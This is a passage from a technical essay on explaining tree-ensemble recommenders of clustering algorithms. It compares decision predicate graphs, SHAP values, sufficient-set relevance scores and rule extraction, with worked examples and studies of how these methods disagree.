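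Because the thresholds are random, two trees will almost never share one, so almost no nodes would merge in a graph of exact predicates. Ceschin and colleagues therefore drop the thresholds and keep only the feature and the direction, such as "petal length, upper side". With 16 features there can be at most 32 such predicates, so the graph is far smaller. But splits at 1 cm and 6 cm now share a node, and as more steps share nodes, the graph can also contain more recombined paths.

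Ceschin and colleagues also gave each outlier a larger weight in the counts, because outliers are rare. With five outliers among 100 cases, a step by an outlier counts 20 times and a step by an ordinary case about 1.05 times. They added a measure, the Inlier-Outlier Propagation Score, which, unlike the LRC, shows whether a predicate tends to lead toward outliers or ordinary cases.

Ceschin and colleagues end each path with the whole forest's classification of that case, because the leaves of an isolation forest contain no class. This is their most useful change for our purposes. If we do the same for the three trees, "more than 10 columns" leads to DBSCAN for the dataset with a high Hopkins statistic and to k-means for the one with a low statistic. The graph then no longer suggests that a large number of columns rules out DBSCAN. It also differs from the graph of the second ensemble, where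 "more than 10 columns" leads only to k-means.

### Which models the method can explain

Arrighi and colleagues and Camilo da Silva and colleagues call the DPG model-agnostic, a term for methods that work on any model, while Ceschin and colleagues call it model-specific. "Model-specific" is the better description, because the algorithm reads thresholds and branches directly from the trees, and a neural network, for example, has none. By "model-agnostic", Arrighi and colleagues seem to mean that the DPG works with many kinds of tree ensemble.

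One can apply it to another kind of model indirectly, by building the graph from a surrogate forest, which *Close to Reality* describes as the typical use. The graph then describes only the surrogate. *Spectral Model Explainer* (Ribeiro, Melquiades and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a truly model-agnostic method for models that classify materials by their spectra. It keeps the predicates, the graph and the LRC, but takes the thresholds from the distribution of the data and measures each predicate's relevance by perturbing the inputs and running the model.

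The graph suits some tree ensembles better than others. It treats each leaf as a vote, which fits a random forest that recommends one of several algorithms. In a boosted model, each leaf holds a correction to add to a running total. When there are two classes, the DPG code turns a positive correction into a vote for one class and any other correction into a vote for the other, regardless of size. If one tree adds 2.0 and nine others each subtract 0.1, the total is 1.1 and the model chooses the first class, but the votes go nine to one against it. With three or more classes, each tree scores a single class, and the code labels all the tree's leaves with that class, including leaves that lower that class's score.

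When a forest predicts a performance measure such as the adjusted Rand index, the software rounds each prediction to two decimal places and gives each distinct value its own node, so leaves that predict 0.71 and 0.72 lead to different nodes. The graph can show which tests come before high predictions, but it doesn't directly show why one pipeline scored higher than another.

### Following one case at a time

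The software now has ways to keep the original paths. It can trace a single case through every tree and draw that case's paths on top of the graph. For the dataset with 12 columns, it would show two paths that end in DBSCAN and one that ends in k-means, which is how the model reaches its recommendation.

An optional mode called execution tracing also stores every complete sequence of predicates that the training cases followed and how many times each occurred. This list distinguishes our two ensembles, because the sequence from a high Hopkins statistic to a low silhouette to more than 10 columns occurs only in the second. In the same mode, the software computes a predicate's LRC from the nodes that the predicate reached within individual runs. The LRC of "Hopkins above 0.8" then no longer counts the two column predicates, so it ties with "silhouette at most 0" at four nodes each. However,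 the drawing still merges the trees and therefore shows recombined paths, and the new LRC still depends on the order of the tests.

The documentation describes a faithfulness score as well, which the software calculates from the traces of individual cases. In the June 2026 version of the code, it is a weighted average of four quantities:

| Quantity | Weight |
|---|---|
| Output fidelity: how often the majority of the traced votes matches the model's prediction | 0.35 |
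| Trace coverage: the share of the predicates and steps in a case's real paths that the explanation includes | 0.30 |
| One minus the recombination rate, which is the share of the explanation's steps that no tree took for this case | 0.20 |
| Evidence margin: the lead of the winning outcome over the runner-up | 0.15 |

Despite its name, the recombination rate cannot detect misleading routes in this version. It is always zero, because the code compares the case's own paths through the trees with the same paths traced a second time. Comparing the merged graph with the traced paths would not be enough, because the rate checks each step separately. In the 12-column dataset, each step of the misleading route occurs in some tree, so only a comparison of complete paths would show that no tree contains all the steps in sequence.

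Applying the formula by hand to the eight datasets of the three-tree example gives fidelity and coverage of 1, a recombination rate of 0 and an average margin of 0.83, for a total score of 0.975. The documentation describes the score as a heuristic summary and states that it concerns the recovery of executed paths. The 0.975 therefore applies to the traces of individual datasets, while the merged graph of the same model still contains a route to the wrong recommendation and a false constraint on the number of columns.

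## Does a SHAP value show which features a recommendation depends on?

In the three-tree example, the column count contributes 0.125 to the score, although changing it would never change the recommendation. We can fix that mismatch by explaining the recommendation instead of the score. A harder problem is that a feature can get a SHAP value of zero even when it alone determines the output we are explaining.

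### A decisive feature with a value of zero

Létoffé and colleagues give an example with two inputs, each 0 or 1:

| *x₁* | *x₂* | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |

In the case to explain, both inputs are 1, so the output is 1. Changing *x₂* does not change the output as long as *x₁* stays at 1.

If all four combinations are equally common, the average output is 0.75. It is 1 among cases with *x₁* = 1, and 1.25 among cases with *x₂* = 1. There are two orders in which to learn the inputs:

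| Order | *x₁* adds | *x₂* adds |
|---|---|---|
| *x₁*, then *x₂* | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| *x₂*, then *x₁* | 1 − 1.25 = −0.25 | 1.25 − 0.75 = 0.5 |
| **Average** | **0** | **0.25** |

Learning *x₁* always moves our guess to 1, the correct output. This raises the guess by 0.25 if we knew nothing before and lowers it by 0.25 if we already knew *x₂*. Shapley's rule averages the two changes, so *x₁* gets a value of 0. *x₂* gets all the credit because an *x₂* of 1 goes with a higher output when *x₁* is 0, even though *x₁* is not 0 here.

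The example also works with outputs that look less contrived than −1/2. A tree that predicts the adjusted Rand index could have the same structure, with 0.6 in place of 1, and 0.3 and 0.7 in place of the other two outputs. The SHAP value of *x₁* is still exactly 0, and that of *x₂* is 0.05.

The cancellation is exact only if the outputs balance. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) describe a family of models whose outputs do. If the outputs for *x₁* = 0 are 1 − 6*α* and 1 + 2*α*, then *x₁* gets 0 and *x₂* gets *α*, which can be as large as we like. If the outputs are slightly out of balance, *x₁* gets a value close to zero and looks just as unimportant on a chart.

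Létoffé and colleagues also present a three-feature tree in which the first feature alone determines the output, yet that feature gets a SHAP value of 0 and the other two get 0.083 and −0.5. This example is weaker because the tree is a classifier, and the calculation averages its class labels (0, 1, 4 and 7) as if they were quantities. The two-feature model predicts a number, so this objection doesn't apply to it. The researchers also construct a continuous model in which the decisive feature gets 0, so the problem doesn't depend on sudden jumps in the output.

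### Sufficient sets and relevant features

To state precisely what SHAP missed, we need a definition of "fixes the output". Let *v* be the case to explain. A set *S* of features is sufficient if

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*v*) for every input *x* that agrees with *v* on all features in *S*.

A sufficient set is minimal if it stops being sufficient when we drop any of its features. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) calls a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. In the two-feature model, the only minimal sufficient set is {*x₁*}, so only *x₁* is relevant, but SHAP gives it a value of 0 and gives the irrelevant feature 0.25.

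For our example dataset with three "yes" answers, Hopkins and the silhouette together guarantee that the meta-model recommends DBSCAN, but neither does so alone. They form the only minimal sufficient set, so the column count is irrelevant.

Which features count as relevant to the score depends on how large a difference we ignore. If the score has to stay at exactly 1, all three features are necessary. If we ignore differences of up to 0.4, fixing Hopkins and the silhouette is enough, because the score can then only be 2/3 or 1, and the column count becomes irrelevant. But if we ignore differences of up to 0.7, the silhouette and the column count are also a minimal sufficient set, so the column count is relevant again. Anyone who applies these definitions to a predicted performance figure has to choose a tolerance and should report it.

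Now take a dataset with a high Hopkins statistic and a high silhouette. The high silhouette alone guarantees that the meta-model recommends k-means, so the Hopkins statistic is irrelevant to this recommendation. The silhouette has a SHAP value of −0.375, and the Hopkins statistic has one of +0.125. An irrelevant feature can therefore have a nonzero SHAP value, even in this simple example.

### Is this a fault in SHAP?

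One can reply that a SHAP value is meant to measure a feature's average contribution over different states of knowledge, not its sufficiency. If we don't yet know the silhouette, a high Hopkins statistic makes a DBSCAN recommendation more likely, so the value of +0.125 is correct in this sense.

Marques-Silva and Huang consider a model with four inputs that outputs 1 if *x₁* is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1, and 0 otherwise. When all four inputs are 0, the output is 0 whatever the value of *x₁*, because the other three are all 0. *x₁* is therefore irrelevant to this output, but it has the largest SHAP value, 0.172, compared with −0.120 for each of the others. Marques-Silva and Huang argue that *x₁* plays no part in producing the 0 or in changing it, so they reject the defense that its positive sign reflects the fact that *x₁* = 0 makes an output of 1 possible.

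The SHAP value is a correct average, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know what this particular output depends on. The dummy axiom guarantees that a feature that never has any effect gets a value of zero. The converse is false, as the two-feature model shows, but people often conclude that a feature with a value of zero has no effect. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of cancer trials that inferred from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) also calls the interpretation of Shapley values as importance ambiguous, despite the axioms.

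### How often it happens

Another reply is that such models may be rare. Marques-Silva and Huang checked every function of four yes-or-no inputs, apart from the two that always give the same output. This makes 65,534 functions with 16 cases each. They report the share of functions with at least one misleading case. Dividing their counts of problems by the total number of cases gives a different impression:

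| Problem | Functions with at least one such case | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero value | 99.67% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature has a value of zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest value of all | 1.90% | 0.16% |

The last column assumes that each case counts at most once for each problem. The most common problem, which affects Hopkins in our k-means example, is also the mildest. A wrong order, which occurs in one case out of ten, is more serious. But these figures cover all possible functions, most of which look like random tables of zeros and ones, and nobody knows how closely trained meta-models resemble them.

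*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the number of functions with each problem grows extremely fast with the number of inputs. This doesn't show that the problems are common, because the total number of functions grows even faster. For four inputs, the proof guarantees only 249 functions in which an irrelevant feature has a nonzero value, while the full count is 65,320.

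SHAP values can rank features misleadingly in models that people have trained, not only in invented ones. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) gives cases in two decision trees from published applications where an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports that on every dataset it examined, some relevant features ranked near the bottom, some irrelevant ones ranked near the top, or both. These results don't show how often the problem would affect someone explaining a clustering recommender. For a small ensemble, one could find out by computing both SHAP values and relevance for every past dataset.

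### Corrected scores

Létoffé and colleagues want to keep Shapley's formula and replace the value function. Instead of the average output, their *v*(*S*) is 1 if the set *S* is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. As we learn the features in some order, there is exactly one point at which the known set becomes sufficient, and the feature we learn at that point gets the full credit. A feature's corrected score is the share of orders in which this happens. (Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik used the same idea in 1954 to measure voting power, by counting how often a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one.)

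In the two-feature model, *x₁* gets 1 and *x₂* gets 0. For the recommendation of DBSCAN in the three-tree example, the credit goes to whichever of Hopkins and the silhouette comes later:

| | Hopkins | Silhouette | Columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation, SHAP | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Recommendation, corrected | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Score, SHAP | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Score, corrected, no tolerance | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

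A corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. It also doesn't depend on how we number the classes, so a meta-model that chooses among ten algorithms doesn't need an arbitrary coding of the algorithms.

In the last row, however, the silhouette and the column count get equal corrected scores, because exact sufficiency requires both, even though the silhouette moves the model's score much more. The corrected scores are never negative, so they don't show whether a feature favors DBSCAN or k-means, and they add up to 1 instead of to the difference from the average prediction. A feature that changes the output for one input in a million can get as high a corrected score as one that changes it for half of all inputs. The definition also covers every conceivable input, including descriptions of datasets that can't exist.

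The main difficulty in computing these scores is checking whether a set of features is sufficient. This is easy for a single decision tree, where one can fix the known features and see whether any leaf with a different output is still reachable. It is hard for many larger models, and the calculation needs a great many such checks. The program nuSHAP, by Marques-Silva and colleagues, therefore checks sufficiency only on a sample. It counts a set as sufficient if no case in the sample agrees with *v* on the set but has a different output. It then estimates the scores from enough random orders of the features to keep the error below 0.0015 with 98.5% probability.

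Marques-Silva and colleagues describe the result as accurate for the data but not necessarily for the model. Suppose the sample for the three trees contains no dataset with both a low Hopkins statistic and a low silhouette. In that sample, a low silhouette always goes with DBSCAN, so the silhouette looks sufficient by itself and scores 1, while Hopkins scores 0, which is the kind of error the correction was meant to prevent. Using the collection of past datasets as the sample can be worse. If no other dataset exactly matches this one on any meta-feature, every feature looks sufficient alone and all the scores are equal, as with conditional SHAP values. Marques-Silva and colleagues let the user count nearby values as equal, but the user must again choose how near.

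On a laptop, nuSHAP took from 1.5 seconds per prediction on small datasets to 48.9 seconds on images of handwritten digits. The general-purpose SHAP methods took from almost no time to 281.3 seconds. But nuSHAP used samples that SHAP had already drawn, so its times may not include running the model. The comparison left out TreeSHAP.

The two programs' rankings often differed. Marques-Silva and colleagues compared the top five features using rank-biased overlap, which gives the most weight to the first places. The average overlap was 0.84 on Iris, which has four features, 0.41 on a spam dataset with 57 features and 0.0 on the digits. Their conclusion that there is "essentially no correlation" between the rankings fits the digits but not the other two datasets. Random rankings would have an average overlap of about 0.41 on Iris and 0.03 on the spam data. They also find it surprising that the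 overlap never reaches 1. But if the measure stops after five places, identical rankings score only 0.97, or 0.94 with four features, which is exactly the highest overlap on Iris.

The two programs measure different things, so a low overlap doesn't by itself show that SHAP is wrong. Other researchers have proposed further measures of the same kind. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) also considers the Banzhaf index, which gives every set of known features equal weight. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) proposes adapting measures from research on database queries.

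### Effects that belong to pairs of features

The zero for *x₁* is the sum of two effects that cancel, and a single number can't show this. Interaction indices make it visible. The Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens introduced in 1999, starts from the amount by which two features together add more than the sum of what each adds alone:

*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*, *j*}) − *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) + *v*(*S*).

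It then averages this amount over the sets *S* of other features, with weights like those in Shapley's formula. In the two-feature model there are no other features, so the index is 1 − 1 − 1.25 + 0.75 = −0.5. SHAP splits this joint effect equally between the two inputs. If we take it out again, *x₁* has an effect of 0.25 by itself and *x₂* has 0.5:

| | *x₁* | *x₂* | Both together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
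| SHAP values | 0 | 0.25 | – | 0.25 |
| With the interaction separate | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

*x₁* no longer looks unimportant, but we still can't tell from the second row that *x₁* alone determines the output, because *x₂* has the larger separate effect.

For the score of the three trees, the index recovers the joint bonuses we used to derive the SHAP values: 0.167 for Hopkins and the silhouette, and 0.083 for the silhouette and the column count. In a larger model, the indices of the pairs include part of any three-way effect, so they hide some detail about triples, as SHAP values do about pairs. The number of pairs also grows quickly with the number of features. The 249 meta-features in the benchmark of Xiao and colleagues form 30,876 pairs, far too many to read when only 131 datasets support them.

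### What no attribution of this kind can guarantee

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a more general limit for every attribution method that is linear and satisfies the efficiency axiom, which they call completeness. Linear here means that if the model adds up separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties.

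A SHAP value alone does not show how the model behaves near one case, for example whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output. If the model has only one feature, the SHAP value is the prediction minus the average prediction. If a meta-model based on Hopkins alone gives a dataset a score of 0.8, and the average score is 0.5, the SHAP value is 0.3. It is 0.3 whether a slightly higher Hopkins value would raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged.

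The theorem extends this to any number of features. For any two patterns of local behavior, such as rising and falling, and any rule for telling them apart from the attributions, the worst-case chances of recognizing each pattern add up to at most 1, which is no better than flipping a coin.

The theorem requires two assumptions. The feature must vary continuously around the case, with some of the background data lying outside that neighborhood. The family of possible models must also be flexible enough to combine any local behavior with piecewise linear behavior elsewhere. One can then change the model far from the case until the attribution takes any desired value, without changing the model's behavior nearby. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough. The output of a tree ensemble changes in steps, so the theorem doesn't cover tree ensembles as stated, but changing the values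 of leaves far from the case can have much the same effect.

The result concerns the worst model in the family, so it doesn't show that SHAP is uninformative about a particular model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested neural networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used SHAP to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. In almost every test, these predictions were about as accurate as random guessing. Simple local methods, such as computing the slope of the output, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

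The test of direction was harsh on SHAP because it took a larger SHAP value as a sign that raising the feature would help. In the three-tree example, the silhouette has a SHAP value of +0.375 because the silhouette is low, and raising it above 0 would reduce the score from 1 to 0. Even for a linear model, a positive SHAP value indicates the direction only if we also know whether the feature is above or below average. Still, Bilodeau and colleagues point to published work in which researchers read the sign this way, so the test measures a mistake that people make.

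### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what you want to know and then running the model on suitable inputs. Suppose we want to detect whether a 5% change in one feature can move the output by more than 1%, and we know that the output never changes faster than the feature does. By their formula, five random trials detect such an effect at least 92% of the time and never give a false positive. If ten features can change together, the same approach takes about 20,000 trials, because the number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

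The output of a tree-based model can change only when a feature crosses a threshold, so we don't need random trials. One run for each interval between a feature's thresholds shows every effect of changing that feature alone. For our example dataset, this takes three runs. A low Hopkins statistic reduces the score to 1/3, a high silhouette reduces it to 0, and more columns reduce it to 2/3. Only the first two changes switch the recommendation to k-means.

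But changing one feature at a time can miss dependence. If a dataset has both a low Hopkins statistic and a high silhouette, either one is enough for the meta-model to recommend k-means, so changing just one has no effect. Changing both switches the recommendation to DBSCAN. A thorough check therefore has to change groups of features together, which brings back the large number of combinations.

### Testing attributions by removing features

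Researchers often judge attributions by a removal test. They replace features with average or background values, starting with the highest-ranked, and measure how quickly the prediction falls. Chen and colleagues ran a test like this on loan applicants. In the three-tree example, removing the silhouette first reduces the expected score from 1 to 0.5, while removing Hopkins first reduces it only to 0.67, so the SHAP ranking does better on this test.

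In the two-feature model, SHAP ranks *x₂* first. Removing *x₂* first leaves the expected output at 1, while removing *x₁* first raises it to 1.25. SHAP's order therefore does better if we judge a ranking by how far the output falls, but worse if we judge it by how much the output changes in either direction.

As with the loan test, an attribution method can do well on a removal test partly because it fills in missing values the same way the test does. The test can also run the model on impossible descriptions, so a fall in the score may only reflect how the model handles such inputs. A good result also doesn't protect against a dishonest supplier, because whoever controls a model can make its attributions look harmless. Vidal and Ferry list manipulation among the general risks of such explanations.

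Retraining the model without a feature avoids the artificial inputs. Raskutti and colleagues define a feature's relevance as how much the lowest error achievable by a given family of models rises when the feature is removed. If the feature has a near-duplicate, the retrained model can use that instead, and the error hardly rises. The feature is therefore replaceable, but the original meta-model may still depend on it heavily.

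Retraining can change the ranking even when nothing is removed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compares SHAP rankings from 50 models trained on the same breast cancer data. For four pairs of closely correlated features, the order within the pair flipped in 28% to 48% of comparisons, where 50% would mean the order was random. So someone who wants to know what clustering recommenders in general depend on would need to train many of them, while the owner of a single dataset needs an explanation of the recommender that was actually used.

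## What do attributions and extracted rules each show that the other misses?

Suppose the three-tree meta-model receives two datasets that both have a high Hopkins statistic and a low silhouette, but one has 5 columns and the other has 12. The exact rule for DBSCAN covers both, so it gives the same explanation for both recommendations. The SHAP explanations differ because the column count adds 0.125 to the narrow dataset's score and subtracts 0.125 from the wide one's. This partly explains why the narrow dataset scores 1 and the wide one scores 2/3.

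SHAP values omit the thresholds that extracted rules state. The silhouette contributes 0.375 to the narrow dataset's score whether it is −0.08 or −0.8, so you can't tell from that contribution that the threshold is 0. Plotting the silhouette's SHAP values for many datasets would show a jump somewhere near 0. But if the closest past datasets have silhouettes of −0.03 and 0.05, the plot shows only that the threshold lies between those two values.

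| Question | What answers it | Answer for the three trees |
|---|---|---|
| Why this algorithm here, and how much did each feature add? | SHAP | Silhouette 0.375, Hopkins 0.25, columns 0.125 |
| Which datasets get DBSCAN? | Rules, if exact or of known fidelity | Hopkins above 0.8 and silhouette at most 0 |
| At what value would the recommendation change? | Exact rules, or rerunning the model | Hopkins at 0.8, or silhouette at 0 |
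| Which features can never change the recommendation? | Exact rules | The column count |
| Which features are never used? | Neither; search the trees for tests | None, since the trees test all three |
| Will DBSCAN really do better on this dataset? | Neither; run both algorithms | Unknown |
| Does the column count help predict which algorithm wins? | Neither; retrain without it and compare | Unknown |

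Neither method reliably identifies unused features. A feature that the model uses can have a SHAP value of zero if its effects cancel, and rule extraction may drop a condition that the trees test.

Rules are also better suited to incomplete information than ordinary SHAP, which needs a complete case. State and colleagues' tool accepts a case with some values missing and returns conditions on the rest. In their introductory example, a tree predicts whether a cup of water is liquid from the room's temperature and the degrees a heater adds. Given only a room temperature of −10 °C, the tool returns the rule that the water is liquid if the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees. If the tree is a surrogate for another model, however, its thresholds may differ from that model's.

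There is often more than one way to change a recommendation. Ji and Darwiche's circuits can list all the shortest changes that flip a forest's decision, and on 17 of 19 datasets fewer than ten descriptions per decision covered them all. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2024) found high levels of disagreement among programs that return only some of the possible changes, and warns that a malicious user could choose an explanation that includes or omits a particular feature.

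### Two correct rankings that disagree

For the narrow dataset, SHAP ranks the silhouette first, with 0.375 against 0.25 for Hopkins. Local reaching centrality (LRC), the share of the graph's other nodes that a predicate leads to, ranks Hopkins first, with 6/7 against 4/7 for the silhouette, and both calculations are correct.

There are several possible reasons for the conflict. SHAP describes one dataset, while LRC describes the whole graph. SHAP here explains the score, not the recommendation. LRC rewards tests near the top of a tree, and merging the trees adds routes that no tree contains. To find out which of these matter, we can change one at a time:

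| Change | Hopkins | Silhouette | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the absolute SHAP values over all eight combinations | 0.167 | 0.25 | Silhouette |
| Compute SHAP for the recommendation | 0.375 | 0.375 | Tie |
| Make trees 1 and 2 test the silhouette first, then recompute LRC | 1/7 | 6/7 | Silhouette |
| Count only the nodes that a predicate reaches within single runs | 4 nodes | 4 nodes | Tie |

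The silhouette ranks first in SHAP because SHAP explains the score, which includes tree 3's vote even though that vote can't change the recommendation. Hopkins ranks first in LRC because we merged the trees and because of the order of the tests. Reordering the tests reverses the LRC ranking but doesn't change the interventional SHAP values. The disagreement isn't caused by comparing one dataset with all of them, since the silhouette still ranks first in SHAP when we average over the datasets.

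Rather than rebuild the trees of a real forest, an analyst can check how near the top a feature is tested, compute SHAP values for both the score and the recommendation, and move the feature across its thresholds to see how much the output changes.

SHAP can also conflict with LRC and betweenness because it scores features, while they score single predicates. Arrighi, Da Silva and Barbon Junior (2025), in *End-to-End Explainability of Machine Learning Pipelines with Decision Predicate Graphs*, generated 400 artificial loan applications from a known formula and trained a forest of 100 trees on them. Betweenness ranked a test on marital status first, and LRC ranked a test on income first. We can use the published formula to calculate how much each feature typically moves the approval score, measured as a standard deviation. This is about 0.35 for the credit score, 0.27 for income, 0.15 for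 the number of children and 0.14 for marital status. Yet the highest-ranked test on the credit score is eighth by betweenness and tenth by LRC.

The forest may not have learned the formula, so this isn't necessarily an error. But marital status has only three values, so the trees share the same few tests on it, while tests on the credit score use many different thresholds. A whole-number meta-feature with few distinct values could gain the same advantage over a continuous one such as the silhouette.

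Two explanations can also conflict because they received slightly different inputs. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes the effect of sorting one continuous feature, age, into bins without changing the classifier. The predicted class changed for only 0.8% to 5.8% of cases, depending on the condition, but for 45% to 94% of cases the SHAP values changed a lot while the class stayed the same. With the three trees, rounding a silhouette of 0.04 to one decimal place would give 0 and move it across the threshold. It is therefore worth checking that SHAP and the extracted rules used the same rounding before comparing them.

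### How often methods disagree, and what people do about it

Interest in such conflicts grew after *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reported interviews with 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-one had seen methods disagree about the same prediction. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. All but one thought the numbers themselves could not be compared directly across methods. An LRC of 6/7 and a SHAP value of 0.375 cannot be compared directly either.

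From the interviews, Krishna and colleagues derived six measures of agreement. For our two rankings they give quite different impressions:

- The top two features are the same, so feature agreement is 1.
- Neither is in the same position, so rank agreement for the top two is 0.
- The rankings order two of the three pairs of features alike, so pairwise agreement is 2/3.
- The rank correlation over all three features is 0.5.

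The two measures that use signs don't apply, because LRC has none.

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: KernelSHAP, four methods based on a model's gradients, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs near one case. For a neural network trained on data about criminal defendants, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for at least some defendants. But on images, LIME and KernelSHAP had an average rank correlation of 0.90. Some of the measures of agreement can be high by chance when there are few features. The data on defendants have seven, and two random rankings of seven features share 71% of their top five on average.

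These results don't show how often SHAP disagrees with extracted rules, because none of the six methods extracts rules. The gradient methods don't work on tree ensembles, so the figure of 14 out of 15 doesn't apply to most meta-models.

In a further study, 25 participants looked at pairs of explanations that Krishna and colleagues selected because they conflicted. When participants saw a disagreement that included KernelSHAP, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time. Their most common reasons for choosing a method were its theory or publication date (33%), a better match with intuition (32%) and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). None of these reasons involves checking the model. Intuition is a particularly poor test when looking for shortcuts, because an accurate explanation of a shortcut should look odd.

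Of the 14 participants who said they encountered disagreements in their everyday work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to resolve them, and two proposed using a measure such as fidelity. Measures of faithfulness don't necessarily resolve the disagreements, though, because *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* reports that they also give conflicting results.

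Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed, because the methods rest on different assumptions. Their argument fits the conflict between LRC and SHAP. It would not justify a disagreement between two programs that compute interventional SHAP values for the same output with the same background data, because those values should agree apart from sampling error.

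### Using rules to say where an attribution holds

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) looks for parts of the data in which different explanations agree. It traces disagreements between attribution methods to features that interact and features that depend on each other. Its program splits the data with threshold tests, as a decision tree does, and chooses the splits that reduce disagreement most.

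The three trees show why this can work. Split the datasets at a silhouette of 0. Above 0, the score is always 0. At or below 0, Hopkins and the column count contribute independently, and the following description gives every score exactly:

- Start from 0.5.
- Add 1/3 if Hopkins is above 0.8; otherwise subtract 1/3.
- Add 1/6 if there are at most 10 columns; otherwise subtract 1/6.

This combines a rule with attributions and contains more information than either alone. Within each region, the silhouette's SHAP value is zero because the split has already accounted for it. The attributions can therefore be interpreted only together with the condition.

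Herbinger and colleagues tested the method on a random forest that predicts hourly bicycle rentals, comparing each feature's effect in individual cases with its average effect. One split left 30% of the original disagreement on new data, up to four regions left 11%, and up to eight left 4%. The disagreement between average effects from interventional and conditional averaging fell less, to 16% with up to eight regions. They note that smoothly varying effects may require many regions. By default, the program requires at least 20 cases per region, so a collection of 131 past datasets could be split into at most six regions.

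Herbinger and colleagues also describe earlier methods that use attributions. CohEx clusters cases by their SHAP values, while FD-Trees splits the data by threshold tests until SHAP and two other measures of a feature's effect agree. The threshold tests are useful because clusters alone often have no readable description.

One can also fit a tree that predicts a feature's SHAP value from the meta-features. In our example, the tree for the Hopkins statistic would split on that statistic and the silhouette, and the splits would show the sign of the effect and when it is largest.

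The rules' conditions need to use the original features. A rule such as "DBSCAN if the SHAP values add up to more than 0.25" has perfect fidelity for the three trees, but only because SHAP values add up to the score minus its average. Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) face a version of this problem in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*. Their networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. For each node, they compute a minimal sufficient set, record which features it contains and how many links away they are, and fit decision trees that predict the network's output from these records. They report fidelity up to 30.2% higher than an earlier method's, with up to 83.8% fewer rules.

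The sufficient set depends on the class that the network predicted, so the trees' inputs contain some information about that class. Applying the rules to a new node also requires running the network and computing a new sufficient set. Each sufficient set comes with a proof, but the global rules are supported only by their measured fidelity.

### Comparisons on network attacks

The most detailed comparisons of these kinds of explanation come from research on detecting attacks on computer networks. In *Investigating Feature Attribution for 5G Network Intrusion Detection*, Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani (2025) explained alerts from an XGBoost model with both SHAP and VoTE-XAI, a program that finds minimal sufficient sets of features. For one type of attack, VoTE-XAI selected 6 of 92 features, while SHAP identified more than 20 as important. The selections differed considerably, but VoTE-XAI didn't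 miss any of SHAP's top-ranked features.

The shorter list is easier to act on, but it is shorter partly because of how the two methods select features. VoTE-XAI removes features one by one and keeps only those it needs to guarantee the alert, whereas SHAP attributes part of the score to any feature that moves it. A single minimal set can also omit an important feature. In our example, either a low Hopkins statistic or a high silhouette is enough to guarantee a k-means recommendation. If a dataset has both, the one the user sees depends on the order in which the program removes features.

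Pereira, Moradbeikie and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Explain Cyberattacks*, applied a decision predicate graph to a forest of 20 trees that sorts network traffic into four classes. They compared LRC with the forest's built-in feature importance rather than SHAP, and found a rank correlation of 0.89. They conclude that the graph preserves the forest's decision structure. I think this is too strong, because built-in importance usually gives more weight to splits that many training cases reach, which tend to be near the top of a tree, and LRC also favors tests near the top. The two can therefore agree without showing which tests occur together.

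A follow-up, *Auditable Flood Attack Detection using Isolation Forest with Decision Predicate Graphs* (Pereira, Zarpelão and Barbon Junior, 2026), does include SHAP. It reports that the graph, SHAP and LIME point to similar families of features, and that the graph adds information about interactions and paths. This is an advantage over a list of attributions, although some of the paths may be recombined.

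### Why agreement is weak evidence

If SHAP and the extracted rules both indicate that a meta-model uses the column count, it probably does. Their agreement can't show that the column count is a good reason to choose DBSCAN, because both methods get their information from the same trees. A disagreement can reveal more mistakes in the software than agreement can.

In the intrusion detector of Pereira, Moradbeikie and colleagues, one of the leading tests, a very low count of acknowledgment packets, holds for 74% of the traffic from flooding attacks but only 1% to 2% of harmless traffic. They warn that if attacks were recorded in longer windows than harmless traffic, tests on packet counts could reflect the windows and not the attacks. A forest trained on such data would rely on those counts, and LRC, built-in importance and SHAP could all rank them highly.

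Developers can deliberately train a model so that different explanation methods agree about it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models both to predict accurately and to limit disagreement between explanation methods. This may make the model easier to describe, but it adds no evidence that the patterns it learned are sound.

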